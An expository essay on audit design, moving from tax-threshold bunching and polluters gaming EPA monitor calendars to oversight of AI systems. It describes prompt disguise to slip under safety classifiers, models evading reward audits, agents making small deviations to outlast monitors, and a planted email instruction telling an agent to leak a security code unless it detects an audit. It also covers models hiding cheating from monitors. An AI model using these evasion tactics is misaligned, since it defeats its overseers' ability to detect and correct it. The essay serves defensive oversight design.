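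There were as many extra firms below the line as would normally report revenue within a €94,000 band, or about 30% more firms than expected between €5.7 million and the line. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez interpret the €94,000, about 1.6% of revenue, as the average reduction in reported revenue among firms close enough to the line to respond, including those that didn't. Many didn't respond, since their estimates imply that there were still about two thirds as many firms just above the line as the curve predicted. Firms that did respond cut their reported revenue by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000.

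Other size rules don't explain the pattern well. Small firms also paid a lower rate of corporate tax, but the revenue limit for that tax break changed over the years, and firms bunched below €6 million every year rather than below that limit. A requirement to hire an outside auditor starts to matter at €4.75 million, where there is a separate, smaller spike.

Firms could also have stayed below the line by actually selling less. Those firms would be relatively productive, needing less material and labor for each euro of sales, so both costs should rise sharply as a share of revenue above the line. Wages did rise, from about 10% of revenue to 11%, but materials fell from almost 80% to 78%. This is consistent with firms below the line hiding revenue, overstating their purchases and paying some wages off the books. Lower sales therefore can't be the only explanation, though this doesn't show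 how much of the bunching was evasion. There is also anecdotal evidence that some owners split one firm into several.

Bunching was strongest where extra auditors could find the most. A manufacturer's customers are mostly other businesses, whose own tax returns can expose sales that the manufacturer leaves out, whereas a restaurant's customers rarely keep receipts. The average reduction was €110,000 to €150,000 in sectors such as metal and equipment manufacturing, and €60,000 to €70,000 for retailers, restaurants and hotels. By the same logic, users have more reason to stay below a cascade's threshold when the check it triggers catches much that the screen misses.

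Bunching also shows only part of the harm from lighter oversight. Taxable profit averaged about 5% of revenue below the line and 6% above it, and the gap persisted far from the line on both sides. A firm with revenue of €4 million gets light oversight without changing anything, so it adds nothing to the bump. Likewise, a harmful prompt that happens to score 0.30 gets light oversight without adding to a bump.

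### Air pollution on days without monitoring

Checks can also be weaker at certain times. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many air monitors measure particle pollution only one day in six. This costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The EPA has published the monitoring days in advance.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution near 1,193 sites on monitored and unmonitored days. In each six-day cycle, pollution was roughly level on the five unmonitored days and dropped on the monitored one. The monitored day falls on a different weekday each cycle, so ordinary weekly traffic can't explain the drop. Zou also looked at places and times where nobody had a reason to respond to the monitoring schedule.

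| Sites or period | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Monitored one day in six | 1.6% |
| Same schedule, after a month when particle levels exceeded the annual standard | More than 7% |
| Same schedule, sites that later closed, while still open | 2.1% |
| Those sites after closing | No clear gap |
| Monitored one day in three | Less than 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Monitored every day | No detectable gap on the same calendar |

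When monitoring sites closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting pollution on monitored days, not moving it to unmonitored ones. The readings therefore understated the usual level of pollution.

Local governments may have helped to coordinate the cuts. The EPA decides whether whole counties meet its standards, so a bad reading can bring costly restrictions on an entire area. Cities can issue warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10% more likely to issue them on monitored days. Zou estimates that the monitoring calendar influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings. This is direct evidence that governments responded to the calendar, but it doesn't show which factories or drivers produced the 1.6% gap.

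The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found larger gaps using alternative measurements. Fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on average when monitors that run one day in three were offline. This conflicts with Zou's finding of almost no gap at such sites, so it is less clear that checking twice as often would solve the problem. Pollution was also about 4% higher when daily monitors were offline. The published calendar can't explain that gap, because daily monitors are scheduled to run every day. Someone may have switched them off on purpose, or smoke or heat may have disabled them.

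The inspector general's results did not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site. The office recommended limiting who receives the calendar and regularly comparing monitor readings with other measurements, and the EPA agreed to both.

State and local agencies run the air pollution monitors, so they may control when checks happen. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 monitors tended to shut down when local governments forecast bad air. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts.

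### Known dates and thresholds that move

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates similar behavior by a company that must report on an AI system over 12 periods. In one simulation, the company reports honestly when it expects an audit and inflates the reported figure by 0.05 at other times. If the company knows the audit dates, the audits never find a discrepancy. If the auditor picks the dates at random and keeps them private, the audits find some discrepancies.

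Burnat and Davidson also tested a rule that audits every later period once an audit finds a gap above 0.04. The company still avoided detection. It knew the dates of the initial audits and reported honestly on those dates, so the extra audits never began.

A company can also move the threshold itself. The auditor in the simulation flags a report when

|reported value − true value| > ε + 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n)

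Here r is the reported value, n is the number of cases behind it, and ε is a fixed tolerance. The square root allows for chance variation, which is larger in small samples. Suppose r is 0.40 and ε is zero. With 1,000 cases, the auditor flags any gap above about 0.03, so it would catch a figure inflated by 0.05. With 100 cases, the threshold rises to almost 0.10 and the same inflated figure passes. A company that can choose how many cases to supply can therefore exaggerate more by supplying fewer. Requiring at least 500 cases would lower the threshold to about 0.04, which is enough to catch the inflated figure.

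These results show which tricks defeat which rules, but not how often real companies would use those tricks, because the simulated companies follow fixed instructions and have no payoffs.

### A test of bunching in training

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Du and colleagues looked for bunching in a language model with 1.7 billion parameters as they trained it to earn high scores from a flawed reward model. As with best-of-N, pushing for higher scores also rewards answers that the reward model overrates. They used the average score from two larger reward models as the measure of true quality. They call the gap between the flawed score and this average *rent*, and measure it in standard deviations.

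The model normally received the flawed score as its reward. When an audit took place, it received

better score − F × max(0, rent − τ)

F sets the size of the fine. τ is a tolerance, set so that about 10% of answers exceeded it before this training began. In a hypothetical example, an answer has a flawed score of 2.0 and a better score of 0.5, so its rent is 1.5. If τ is 1.0 and F is 20, the answer earns 2.0 without an audit and −9.5 with one.

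Random audits picked answers regardless of their scores. Targeted audits used a second flawed reward model, built from a different family of language models. They checked an answer whenever the first reward model scored it higher than the second did by more than a fixed amount. This gap was the allocation signal, and the threshold initially selected 5% of answers. The model being trained could learn about the rule only through its rewards.

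Wang and colleagues then compared the disagreement scores with a smooth curve, leaving out a window just below the audit threshold.

| Measure | Excess mass below the threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted audits | 3.7% | 0.1% to 7.5% |
| Random audits | 0.1% | −1.1% to 1.3% |
| Difference | 3.6 points | −0.2 to 7.6 points |

Under random audits, the same score had no effect on who was checked, so those runs give the size of the bump the method measures when staying below a threshold has no benefit. The difference is in the predicted direction, but its interval includes zero. It is also small compared with the roughly 30% excess among Spanish firms, though the windows aren't directly comparable.

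The curve may overstate the effect slightly. Wang and colleagues left out only cases below the threshold, whereas the Spanish study left out cases on both sides. If the fines reduced the number of answers just above the threshold, they would have lowered the curve and made the bump below the threshold look larger. This could exaggerate real avoidance, but it wouldn't create a bump if the model ignored the threshold.

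The model didn't escape audits overall. Training widened the disagreement between the two reward models, so the targeted rule ended up auditing 8.2% of answers instead of 5%. Any avoidance was confined to answers close to the audit threshold. The result is a first sign that training can produce bunching in a small model. It doesn't show large-scale evasion, and it doesn't directly test deployed models, which are much larger and may face quite different checks.

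The growth in audits is also a practical problem. Each run produced about 307,000 answers, so auditing 5% of them takes about 15,000 audits and auditing 8.2% takes about 25,000. A developer with a fixed budget would have had to raise the threshold during training or stop auditing early. With random auditing, the rate stayed at 5%.

### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

Wang and colleagues evaluated each audit rule by its effect on the finished model. Two judge models compared the finished model's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts, and the table shows how often they preferred the finished model's.

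| Audit rule | Answers audited | Fine (F) | Finished model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Random, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Better score for every answer | 100% | 0 | 75.7% |

Targeted audits gave the best result of any partial scheme, but they checked more answers than the random 5% rule. Per thousand audits, the improvement over no audits was about the same, at 0.26 percentage points for targeted audits and 0.28 for random ones. Extra random audits helped much less, since raising the rate from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits but added only half a percentage point. Wang and colleagues didn't test random audits at the targeted rule's rate of 8.2%, so the experiment can't show which rule is better for the same number of checks.

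The three random rules with fines have the same expected fine, because the audit rate multiplied by the fine F is always 1. In the earlier lending model, frequent audits with mild penalties deter a given person as well as rare audits with severe ones. In this experiment, frequent audits worked better. Each tenfold increase in audit frequency, with a matching cut in the fine, raised the preference rate by 3.9 points (interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%.

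The likely reason is that this model learned only from fines it received, whereas a person who knows the penalty can take it into account before anyone is caught. Each training step used 512 answers. At the start, when about 10% of answers exceeded the tolerance, a 2% audit rate would have produced about one fine per step and a 20% rate about ten. Rare fines were also so large that a few answers dominated each update, which makes training erratic.

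More audits also meant that more of the scores the model learned from were accurate, which could explain part of the improvement. To test this, Wang and colleagues audited 5% of answers without fines. This raised the preference rate by only 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points when the same number of audits carried fines. They didn't repeat the test with 20% of answers audited, where accurate scores would make up four times as much of the reward.

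All the audit experiments used one small model and one flawed reward model, mostly with three runs per rule. The results support frequent, mild penalties in this kind of training, but a person deciding whether to risk a ban, or a model that can reason about a penalty it has never received, might respond differently.

### Small deviations that add up

Someone who stays just below a threshold may still be caught if the monitor considers many cases together. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee et al., 2026) analyzes a game in which a monitor expects outputs from one model while an agent secretly supplies outputs from another. The monitor collects evidence from each output and stops the agent once it has enough. The agent tries to earn as much total reward as possible before it is stopped.

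When the monitor allows only a very small chance α of a false alarm, the average number of outputs before detection is approximately

ln(1/α)/D

D measures how different the two models' outputs are, as the average evidence each output provides. If α is 1%, detection takes about 460 outputs when D is 0.01 and about 4,600 when D is 0.001.

The agent's total reward is the reward per output multiplied by this number, so it does best by maximizing reward per unit of D. Suppose a bold change earns 1 point per output with D at 0.01, and a subtle one earns 0.3 points with D at 0.001. The bold change earns about 460 points before detection, and the subtle one earns about 1,380. An agent facing a long-running monitor may therefore do best by making small deviations over a long period.

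No single output in this game is safe just because it falls below a threshold. But the monitor needs a detailed model of both the expected behavior and the likely deviation, and a way to link outputs from the same source. A developer can meet these conditions more easily when testing whether a company is secretly serving a modified model, one of the uses Harris and colleagues tested. They are harder to meet with chat users, who can spread their attempts over several accounts.

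### Looking for bunching in a chat service

A developer could apply the tax economists' method to its own logs. If the curve were exactly right, about 3,000 prompts in the window would distinguish an excess of 3.7% from chance. A large service would collect that many quickly, so the main difficulty would be getting the curve's shape right.

Moving the threshold would help show whether a bump in scores just below it comes from the traffic or from the scorer. If a service lowered its escalation threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 and the bump moved to just below 0.75, something in the traffic was probably responding to the threshold. If the bump stayed at 0.80, it more likely came from the scorer. Zou used the same reasoning when monitoring sites closed.

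A bump would still not show whether users were rewording their prompts honestly, like the nurse, or disguising them. Bunching is also more likely below a threshold that triggers a visible refusal than below one that triggers a second check, because users can't easily stay just below a threshold they never notice crossing.

The method works least well against the most effective rewording. For example, a user who rewords a harmful prompt until its score falls from 0.90 to 0.20 adds nothing to the count of scores just below 0.80.

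## What random checks can and cannot deter

A developer has to review some prompts regardless of score to catch a user whose disguised prompt scores far below the threshold. Developers can do only a few of these reviews, so much of the reviews' value has to come from discouraging users from disguising prompts.

### How often a check has to happen

Suppose a harmful answer is worth G to a user if nobody reviews the exchange. If a reviewer catches it, the user doesn't get the answer and also loses L, such as the value of an account. If this happens with probability p, the user's expected payoff is

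(1 − p)G − pL

Trying isn't worthwhile when this is zero or less, which means

p ≥ G/(G + L)

This is the lending model's condition p·Δ ≥ D for someone who can fake at no cost and has no honest alternative. In that case, Δ = G + L and D = G.

For the service that receives 10,000 prompts a day and can review 1,000, suppose that L is 20 times G, that disguising a risky prompt takes users no effort, and that reviewers always recognize a harmful exchange. The required rate is then 1/21, or about 4.8%.

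| Rule | Chance of review for a disguised prompt | Deters the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every prompt | 10% | Yes |
| Review the 1,000 highest scores | 0% | No |
| Review all 500 risky-looking prompts, plus 500 of the rest at random | 5.3% | Yes, narrowly |

Under the top-1,000 rule, no penalty can deter disguise, because reviewers never see a disguised prompt. The mixed rule does deter it, though by a small margin, and unlike the flat rule it still reviews every risky-looking prompt. At a 5.3% chance of review, the loss has to be at least 18 times the gain. If the number of ordinary-looking prompts grew from 9,500 to more than 10,500 a day, 500 random reviews would no longer be enough to deter disguise.

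If the review comes too late to block the answer, the condition becomes p ≥ G/L. Here G/L is 5%, so the mixed rule still barely meets it.

### Weak reviews and costly disguises

Reviewers also miss things. If they recognize a harmful exchange with probability d, the chance of being caught is p·d, so the required review rate rises to

p ≥ G/[d(G + L)]

If reviews catch only 80% of harmful exchanges (d = 80%), the service needs a random review rate of 6.0%, and the 5.3% floor is no longer enough to deter. The developer could raise the number of random reviews from 500 to about 566, or improve the reviews until they catch at least 90.5% of harmful exchanges.

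If disguising a prompt makes the answer less useful, the developer needs fewer random checks to deter the user. A disguise that halves the answer's value reduces the user's potential gain from G to G/2, and the required rate of checks falls by about half.

| Loss if caught | Free disguise, perfect reviews | Free disguise, 80% detection | Disguise that halves the value, 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
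| 100G | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 20G | 4.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| 5G | 16.7% | 20.8% | 11.4% |
| G | 50% | 62.5% | 41.7% |
| Only the answer | 100% | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

Repeated checks can make up for a low detection rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects a flaw in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular flaw is 32% in one audit and 68.6% over three. This assumes the flaw stays in place and each audit has an independent chance of finding it. But a chat exchange usually gets at most one review, and a disguise that fools a reviewer once will probably fool the same reviewer again.

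Random checks are more likely to catch an account that sends many harmful requests. If 5.3% of requests are reviewed at random and every review of a harmful request catches it, the chance of catching the account at least once passes 50% after 13 harmful requests.

### The lowest rate a user can reach

All three rules for the example service review 10% of prompts on average, but one of them deters nobody who can disguise a prompt. Such a user will choose the appearance that best combines a low review rate with little effort, and the average review rate across everyone else's prompts doesn't affect that choice.

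Suppose the service reviews 11% of its 9,000 text prompts and none of the 1,000 that include an audio file, because its reviewers have no tool for audio. The overall review rate is 9.9%, about twice the required rate. But anyone who can put a request into an audio file avoids review, and would even if the service doubled the rate for text. Moving 50 of the text reviews to audio would raise the audio rate to 5%, which is enough.

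The minimum check rate can be lower where faking an appearance reduces what the faker gains. If turning a request into audio halved the answer's value, a 2.4% rate for audio would deter as well as a 4.8% rate does for text. The minimum audit rate for a model's own reports relies on the same idea.

### Committing to a random plan

Checking every target at the same rate wastes checks when some targets are more valuable than others. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) analyzes how to divide a limited number of audits among targets and how severely to punish violations. Its example is a hospital that audits employees' access to patient records.

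The hospital commits to a probability pᵢ of auditing each record i and to a punishment x between 0 and 1. The employee knows the probabilities and the punishment, but not which record the hospital will audit. The employee then chooses the record with the highest expected payoff,

pᵢ(aᵢ − x) + (1 − pᵢ)uᵢ

where uᵢ is the gain from snooping if nobody audits the record, and aᵢ is the gain before punishment if somebody does. The hospital bears a cost that grows with x whether or not it catches anyone, because heavy fines create a fearful workplace.

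Suppose two records are worth 0.6 and 0.3 to the employee, and the hospital can audit one of them. An audited employee gains nothing and is punished.

| Punishment | Chance of auditing the 0.6 record | Chance of auditing the 0.3 record | Employee's best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 40% | 0.06 |
| 0.43 | 59% | 41% | Just below 0 |

In each row, the hospital audits the more valuable record just often enough to make both records equally attractive to the employee. Moving audits from one record to the other would make the record that lost them the better target. As the punishment increases, the split becomes more even, because the difference in value matters less relative to the punishment. The hospital doesn't audit a record that the employee would ignore even without audits.

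The best plan is easy to find when the punishment is fixed. It is harder to find when the hospital also chooses the punishment, x, because the hospital's payoff can rise and fall several times as x increases, so a simple search may settle on the wrong value. Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm that gets as close to the best plan as desired in a reasonable time.

The hospital only has to hide the random draw. The plan itself works even if the hospital publishes it. Blocki and colleagues treat this as a requirement, following the computer security principle that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret.

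The same reasoning applies to the order in which reviewers read alerts. Suppose a service gets 500 alerts a day for each of biology, hacking and fraud, and can review 1,000 in total. If reviewers always follow that order, they never read a fraud alert. If they draw the order at random each morning, each kind has a two-thirds chance of review. They could also put biology first every day and toss a coin between the other two, which gives review rates of 100% for biology and 50% each for hacking and fraud. The developer can choose among these plans by comparing each rate with what people stand to gain and lose from that kind of misuse.

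### Whom to audit

Audits can be limited to people who had a reason to lie. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2021), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study agencies that accept people whose scores reach a threshold. The best policy is to audit everyone who could have benefited from lying with equal probability. If an agency has 100 audits and 1,000 applicants, but only 300 made claims that could have won acceptance falsely, it can audit each of those 300 with a probability of 33% instead of auditing everyone with a probability of 10%. But this group can be hard to identify.

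Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, extend the problem to several levels of benefit. Someone who falsely claims level k receives pay(k), and pays a penalty pen(k) if audited. To hold the expected value of lying down to u, the agency audits claims at level k with probability

(pay(k) − u)/pen(k)

Suppose the benefits are $100, $200 and $300, and the penalty is twice the amount claimed. People entitled to $100 have no reason to lie if a false claim brings in no more than $100 on average, after penalties. The agency therefore audits 25% of $200 claims, 33% of $300 claims and no $100 claims. If audits are expensive, it might let that average rise to $150 by auditing only 12.5% of $200 claims and 25% of $300 claims. People entitled to $100 would then lie, but everyone entitled to more would stay honest.

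Das and colleagues assume that people who are indifferent between several claims choose the one that is worst for the agency. The agency therefore has to set its rates slightly higher than the formula gives. For the same reason, an exact optimum may not exist, although the agency can get as close to one as it likes. Das and colleagues also assume, among other things, that the population is so large that no one person can affect the overall pattern of claims. Under these assumptions, the agency gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before it sets its rates.

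A benefits agency can leave low claims unchecked because applicants gain from high ones. In a chat service, users gain by appearing harmless, so the formula puts random checks on harmless-looking prompts, which a rule based on risk scores would skip.

In this model, a higher penalty never harms the agency. But the model assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, so the agency never punishes an honest person. That assumption fails if a reviewer can't tell a nurse's rewording from a disguise.

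### Putting chance into the rule itself

A designer can also randomize the decision instead of the audit. In Braverman and Garg's admissions example, applicants are qualified if their true score is above 50, and acceptance is worth the effort of inflating a score by at most 2 points. A threshold of 52 therefore gives perfect decisions, but qualified applicants just above 50 must inflate their scores to be accepted. Braverman and Garg proved that if the designer counts this wasted effort as well as errors, the most efficient rule generally involves chance.

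For example, the probability of acceptance could rise steadily from 0 at a score of 49 to 1 at a score of 51. Gaining a point raises the chance of acceptance by at most 50 percentage points. That increase is worth no more than the effort it takes, so nobody has a reason to inflate their score. Suppose 100 applicants start within each one-point range. The random rule makes about 50 wrong decisions and causes no wasted effort. The threshold of 52 makes no wrong decisions, but qualified applicants spend a total effort worth 100 acceptances. The random rule is better unless the harm from an error is more than twice what acceptance is worth to an applicant.

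It is hard to sustain, though. Once everyone submits honest scores, the designer could do better that day by accepting everyone at 50 or above and no one else. If applicants expect this, they start inflating their scores again.

Results on repeated decisions also limit what randomization can achieve. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a learner that draws a classifier at random for each person it judges. The paper builds on an earlier finding that if people see the drawn classifier before they respond, the learner can make its excess errors per person, compared with the best fixed rule, shrink toward zero. When people see only the probabilities, the total excess may keep growing in proportion to the number of people.

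Even then, the advantage of randomizing can fade. Suppose that one of the candidate rules is perfect, that the rules have complexity d, and that each person can choose among up to Δ disguises. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes over T people in the worst case is the smaller of

√(Td) and dΔ

The second is the existing limit for learners that don't randomize. With d at 5 and Δ at 1,000, randomization could reduce mistakes from about 5,000 to about 500 over 50,000 people. After 5 million people, the two limits are equal and randomization no longer has an advantage.

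These results don't justify announcing audits in advance, because a person who learns that no audit is coming has no check to satisfy, while one who sees the randomly drawn classifier must still satisfy it.

### The case for targeting

Random checks spend most of their effort on harmless exchanges. If five of each day's 9,500 ordinary-looking prompts are harmful, 500 random reviews a day find one about every four days. When people don't adjust their behavior to the checks, a developer does better by using what it knows about risk to choose which prompts to review.

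William Press, in *Strong Profiling Is Not Mathematically Optimal for Discovering Rare Malfeasors* (2009), worked out how far to go. Suppose one person in a group is an offender, person i is the offender with probability pᵢ, and each check picks person i with probability qᵢ, regardless of earlier checks. The expected number of checks before the offender turns up is

Σ pᵢ/qᵢ

In a group of 100, suppose ten people each have a 5% chance of being the offender, and the other 90 share the remaining 50% equally. Uniform random checks take 100 attempts on average to find the offender. Checking people in proportion to their risk also takes 100, because the screeners keep checking the same innocent high-risk people. The best rule makes each person's chance of being checked, qᵢ, proportional to the square root of their chance of being the offender, pᵢ, and takes 80 attempts. Each high-risk person then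 gets 2.5% of the checks, compared with 1% under uniform checking and 5% under proportional checking.

This result assumes that screeners don't remember whom they have already cleared. If they kept a record, they could start with the ten people most likely to be the offender and check nobody twice. The result also assumes that the offender can't change pᵢ. Square-root sampling gives everyone with a nonzero risk some chance of being checked, but that chance may be too low to deter them.

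Evidence from Indian factories gives stronger support for targeting. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. They assigned the extra inspections at random, and compliance with pollution limits improved only slightly. The regulator had already been aiming its own inspections at the worst polluters, and the random inspections found fewer extreme violations than the regulator's own. The paper's model implies that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduced pollution about three times as much as a random one.

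The regulator had local knowledge that plants couldn't easily disguise, such as their past record. A chat service is in a weaker position because users write the text it scores. In the training experiment with fines described earlier, targeted audits gave about the same improvement per audit as random ones.

Targeting can also reveal a problem sooner. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) studies a monitor that sees every input but can check only some cases for errors. If it checks one case in 100, an increase in errors just after a check goes unnoticed for at least 99 cases. Cao proved that any rule that schedules checks using only past check results has a worst-case delay of about this size. A monitor that starts checking intensively when the inputs change can avoid this delay.

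Inputs can change without raising a model's error rate. A model trained on income data from California faced similarly large shifts in Washington, D.C., and South Dakota, but its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. In Cao's experiments, harmless shifts made the monitor check almost every case, which is what someone trying to exhaust the checking budget would want. Cao's hybrid rule reserves part of the budget for checks that don't depend on the inputs, to catch increases in error that leave the inputs looking the same, including those caused by successful disguise.

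*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits alongside triggered ones for groups of AI agents that might collude, so that the agents don't learn to behave well only when they expect to be checked.

### Keeping up checks that find nothing

If a minimum rate of random review deters people from disguising prompts, the reviews will find almost nothing. Someone under pressure to save money will then want to cut the reviews or move them to riskier prompts, which would make disguise worthwhile again.

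Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyze this problem for two AI agents in training. A solver does a task, and an auditor decides whether to check the result. Misbehaving gives the solver an extra benefit Ω. Getting caught lowers its reward from r_A to r_M. Good behavior pays when the chance of an audit is at least

Ω/(r_A − r_M)

The auditor earns r_catch for catching misbehavior, pays r_audit for each audit, and loses r_fp when it challenges good work. Auditing pays only while the share of good work is below

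(r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

Neither agent can gain by changing its behavior alone when the audit rate and the share of good work equal these two values. Suppose Ω is 1 and the penalty for getting caught is 20. The auditor then checks 5% of the work. If a catch earns the auditor 10, an audit costs 1 and a false alarm costs 2, 75% of the work is good. Doubling the penalty to 40 cuts the audit rate to 2.5% but leaves the share of good work at 75%, because the auditor checks less once the solver improves. Doubling the reward for a catch raises the share to 86%.

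A developer can avoid this by committing to an audit rate in advance, as the hospital does in *Audit Games*. Agarwal and colleagues instead kept changing the rewards during training. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, one to write programs and one to write tests that expose bugs. The first could also decline a task. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards based on how the two copies performed on other problems.

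The share of responses that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards or without an auditor, that share ended between 59.8% and 62.2%. On a separate set of 400 programming tasks, it was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% under one of the fixed-reward schemes. Part of the reduction came from the model declining more tasks, and it solved fewer of the 400 tasks than it did under that fixed-reward scheme.

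Each version had only one training run. The experiment also changed several rewards at once for both the worker and the checker, so it doesn't isolate the effect of audits. It is stronger evidence that a developer should set the two agents' rewards together than that any particular audit rate deters a model.

### Keeping the draw secret

A random check deters only if nobody can predict it. If a service reviews every twentieth prompt from each account, anyone who works out the pattern can send harmless prompts when a review is due. A poor random number generator, or a draw computed from something the user can see, creates the same weakness. Raising the review rate from 5% to 50% would roughly halve the number of unreviewed prompts, but anyone who could predict which ones they were could still misuse them without risk of review.

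*Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) studies how an AI agent can learn before it acts whether it has been randomly selected for an audit. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize an inbox, and one email contains a planted instruction to forward a security code unless the agent sees an audit notice. In a simulation with 20% audits, an agent that followed this instruction perfectly attempted the violation in 79.2% of episodes, but the rate estimated from the audits was zero.

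A real model, GPT-4.1 mini, followed such an instruction less consistently. It attempted the violation in 22.1% of cases without the notice and 14.6% with it. That difference was still enough to make the audits misleading. The audits' upper limit is designed to be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. In repeated samples from these results, it met that condition less than 1% of the time with the notice and 99% of the time without it.

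Less obvious signals can also reveal a random check. In the monitor that Zhu and colleagues built, audits ran before the agent acted, and the delay this caused showed up in the timestamps the agent received. A program designed to exploit the delay defeated the audits. A language model told to skip the violation when responses were slow showed an effect in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant.

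The simplest way to keep an agent from learning in advance whether it will be audited is to make the random draw, and run any audit, after the agent has committed to an action. An audit that late can't block the action. If the check has to come before the action, the system can run it silently, provided that the check changes neither the output nor the timing.

Zhu and colleagues credit *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) with showing that random checks deter a payoff-maximizing agent only if it cannot find out before acting whether it will be checked. In the airport studies, purely random selection met this condition because what happened on one trip did not help predict the next. Keeping the selection secret does not help, however, if the agent can hide the violation from the audit itself.

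### What a model has to lose

The formula assumes that getting caught carries a penalty. A person may lose money, an account or a reputation. For a model in training, the penalty is a change in reward. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behavior more likely, not that the model thinks about rewards.

A developer may simply withhold the reward from a model caught cheating. L is then zero, and by the formula only a certain check deters. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, adds concealment to this picture. In his mathematical model, undetected cheating earns a reward of 1 and costs k. Hiding it costs a further c. The monitor detects open cheating with probability d_O and hidden cheating with a lower probability d_K. Hiding pays better than cheating openly when

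d_O − d_K > c

If the model can't solve the task honestly, giving up earns zero. Withholding the reward then removes hidden cheating only when

d_K > 1 − c − k

With c and k both at 0.05, the monitor has to detect more than 90% of hidden cheating. At lower detection rates, the model switches from open to hidden cheating, and the developer may see fewer flags and conclude that the penalty worked. The penalty can restore honest work on tasks that the model is confident it can solve.

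A fine on top of the lost reward can help deter cheating, but it must be larger when detection is worse. If the monitor detects 10% of hidden cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest work, the fine must be about nine times the reward. If it flags honest work as often as hidden cheating, no fine is large enough. A fine also increases the advantage of hidden cheating over open cheating. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves training rewards unchanged for samples that its misalignment monitors flag, because changing them could train models to conceal misalignment.

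Two other fixes don't depend on catching the model cheating. A developer can remove the flaw that made cheating possible, so that cheating earns no reward. Or the developer can reward the model for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, and check some of those reports.

After training, a threat may have no effect on a model. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and kept offending. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's instructions asked it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as something to avoid.

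Other models do respond to their circumstances, though unpredictably. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), one cue reduced cheating by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43% but had no effect on DeepSeek and Qwen models. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) found that fully disclosing monitoring and punishments to groups of AI agents made corruption worse. A developer therefore has to measure how a particular model responds to checks rather than infer it from a payoff table.

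*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* proposes a way to discipline an AI when the overseer can't punish it. The overseer hides whether a task is real or a test, so a misaligned AI that misbehaves risks revealing itself. This resembles a random audit in which an AI that is caught loses the chance to act later. It works only if the AI can't tell tests from real tasks and cares about what happens afterward.

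### People and harms that a floor doesn't stop

Many users of a chat service also have little to lose. If a banned user can replace an account for 26 cents, a 5.3% floor deters only gains of up to about 1.5 cents, even with perfect detection. If replacing it costs $100, the limit is about $5.60. Making accounts harder to replace would deter more than a modest increase in random reviews.

Random checks don't deter people who will accept any loss or who don't think about consequences. A 5.3% minimum review rate still lets 94.7% of disguised requests through unreviewed, and if one of the answers helps someone cause a catastrophe, no later penalty can undo the harm. For subjects where that could happen, the developer needs a check that runs on every exchange and blocks harmful answers before the user receives them.

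Random reviews can still show how much such a check misses. Suppose the 500 random reviews find nothing harmful in a day, and reviewers recognize every harmful exchange they read. If the other 9,500 prompts included 55 harmful ones, the reviews would still have had about a 5% chance of missing them all, so one clean day can't rule out dozens of harmful prompts. After 30 clean days in a row, the limit is roughly 55 harmful prompts for the whole month, or about two a day.
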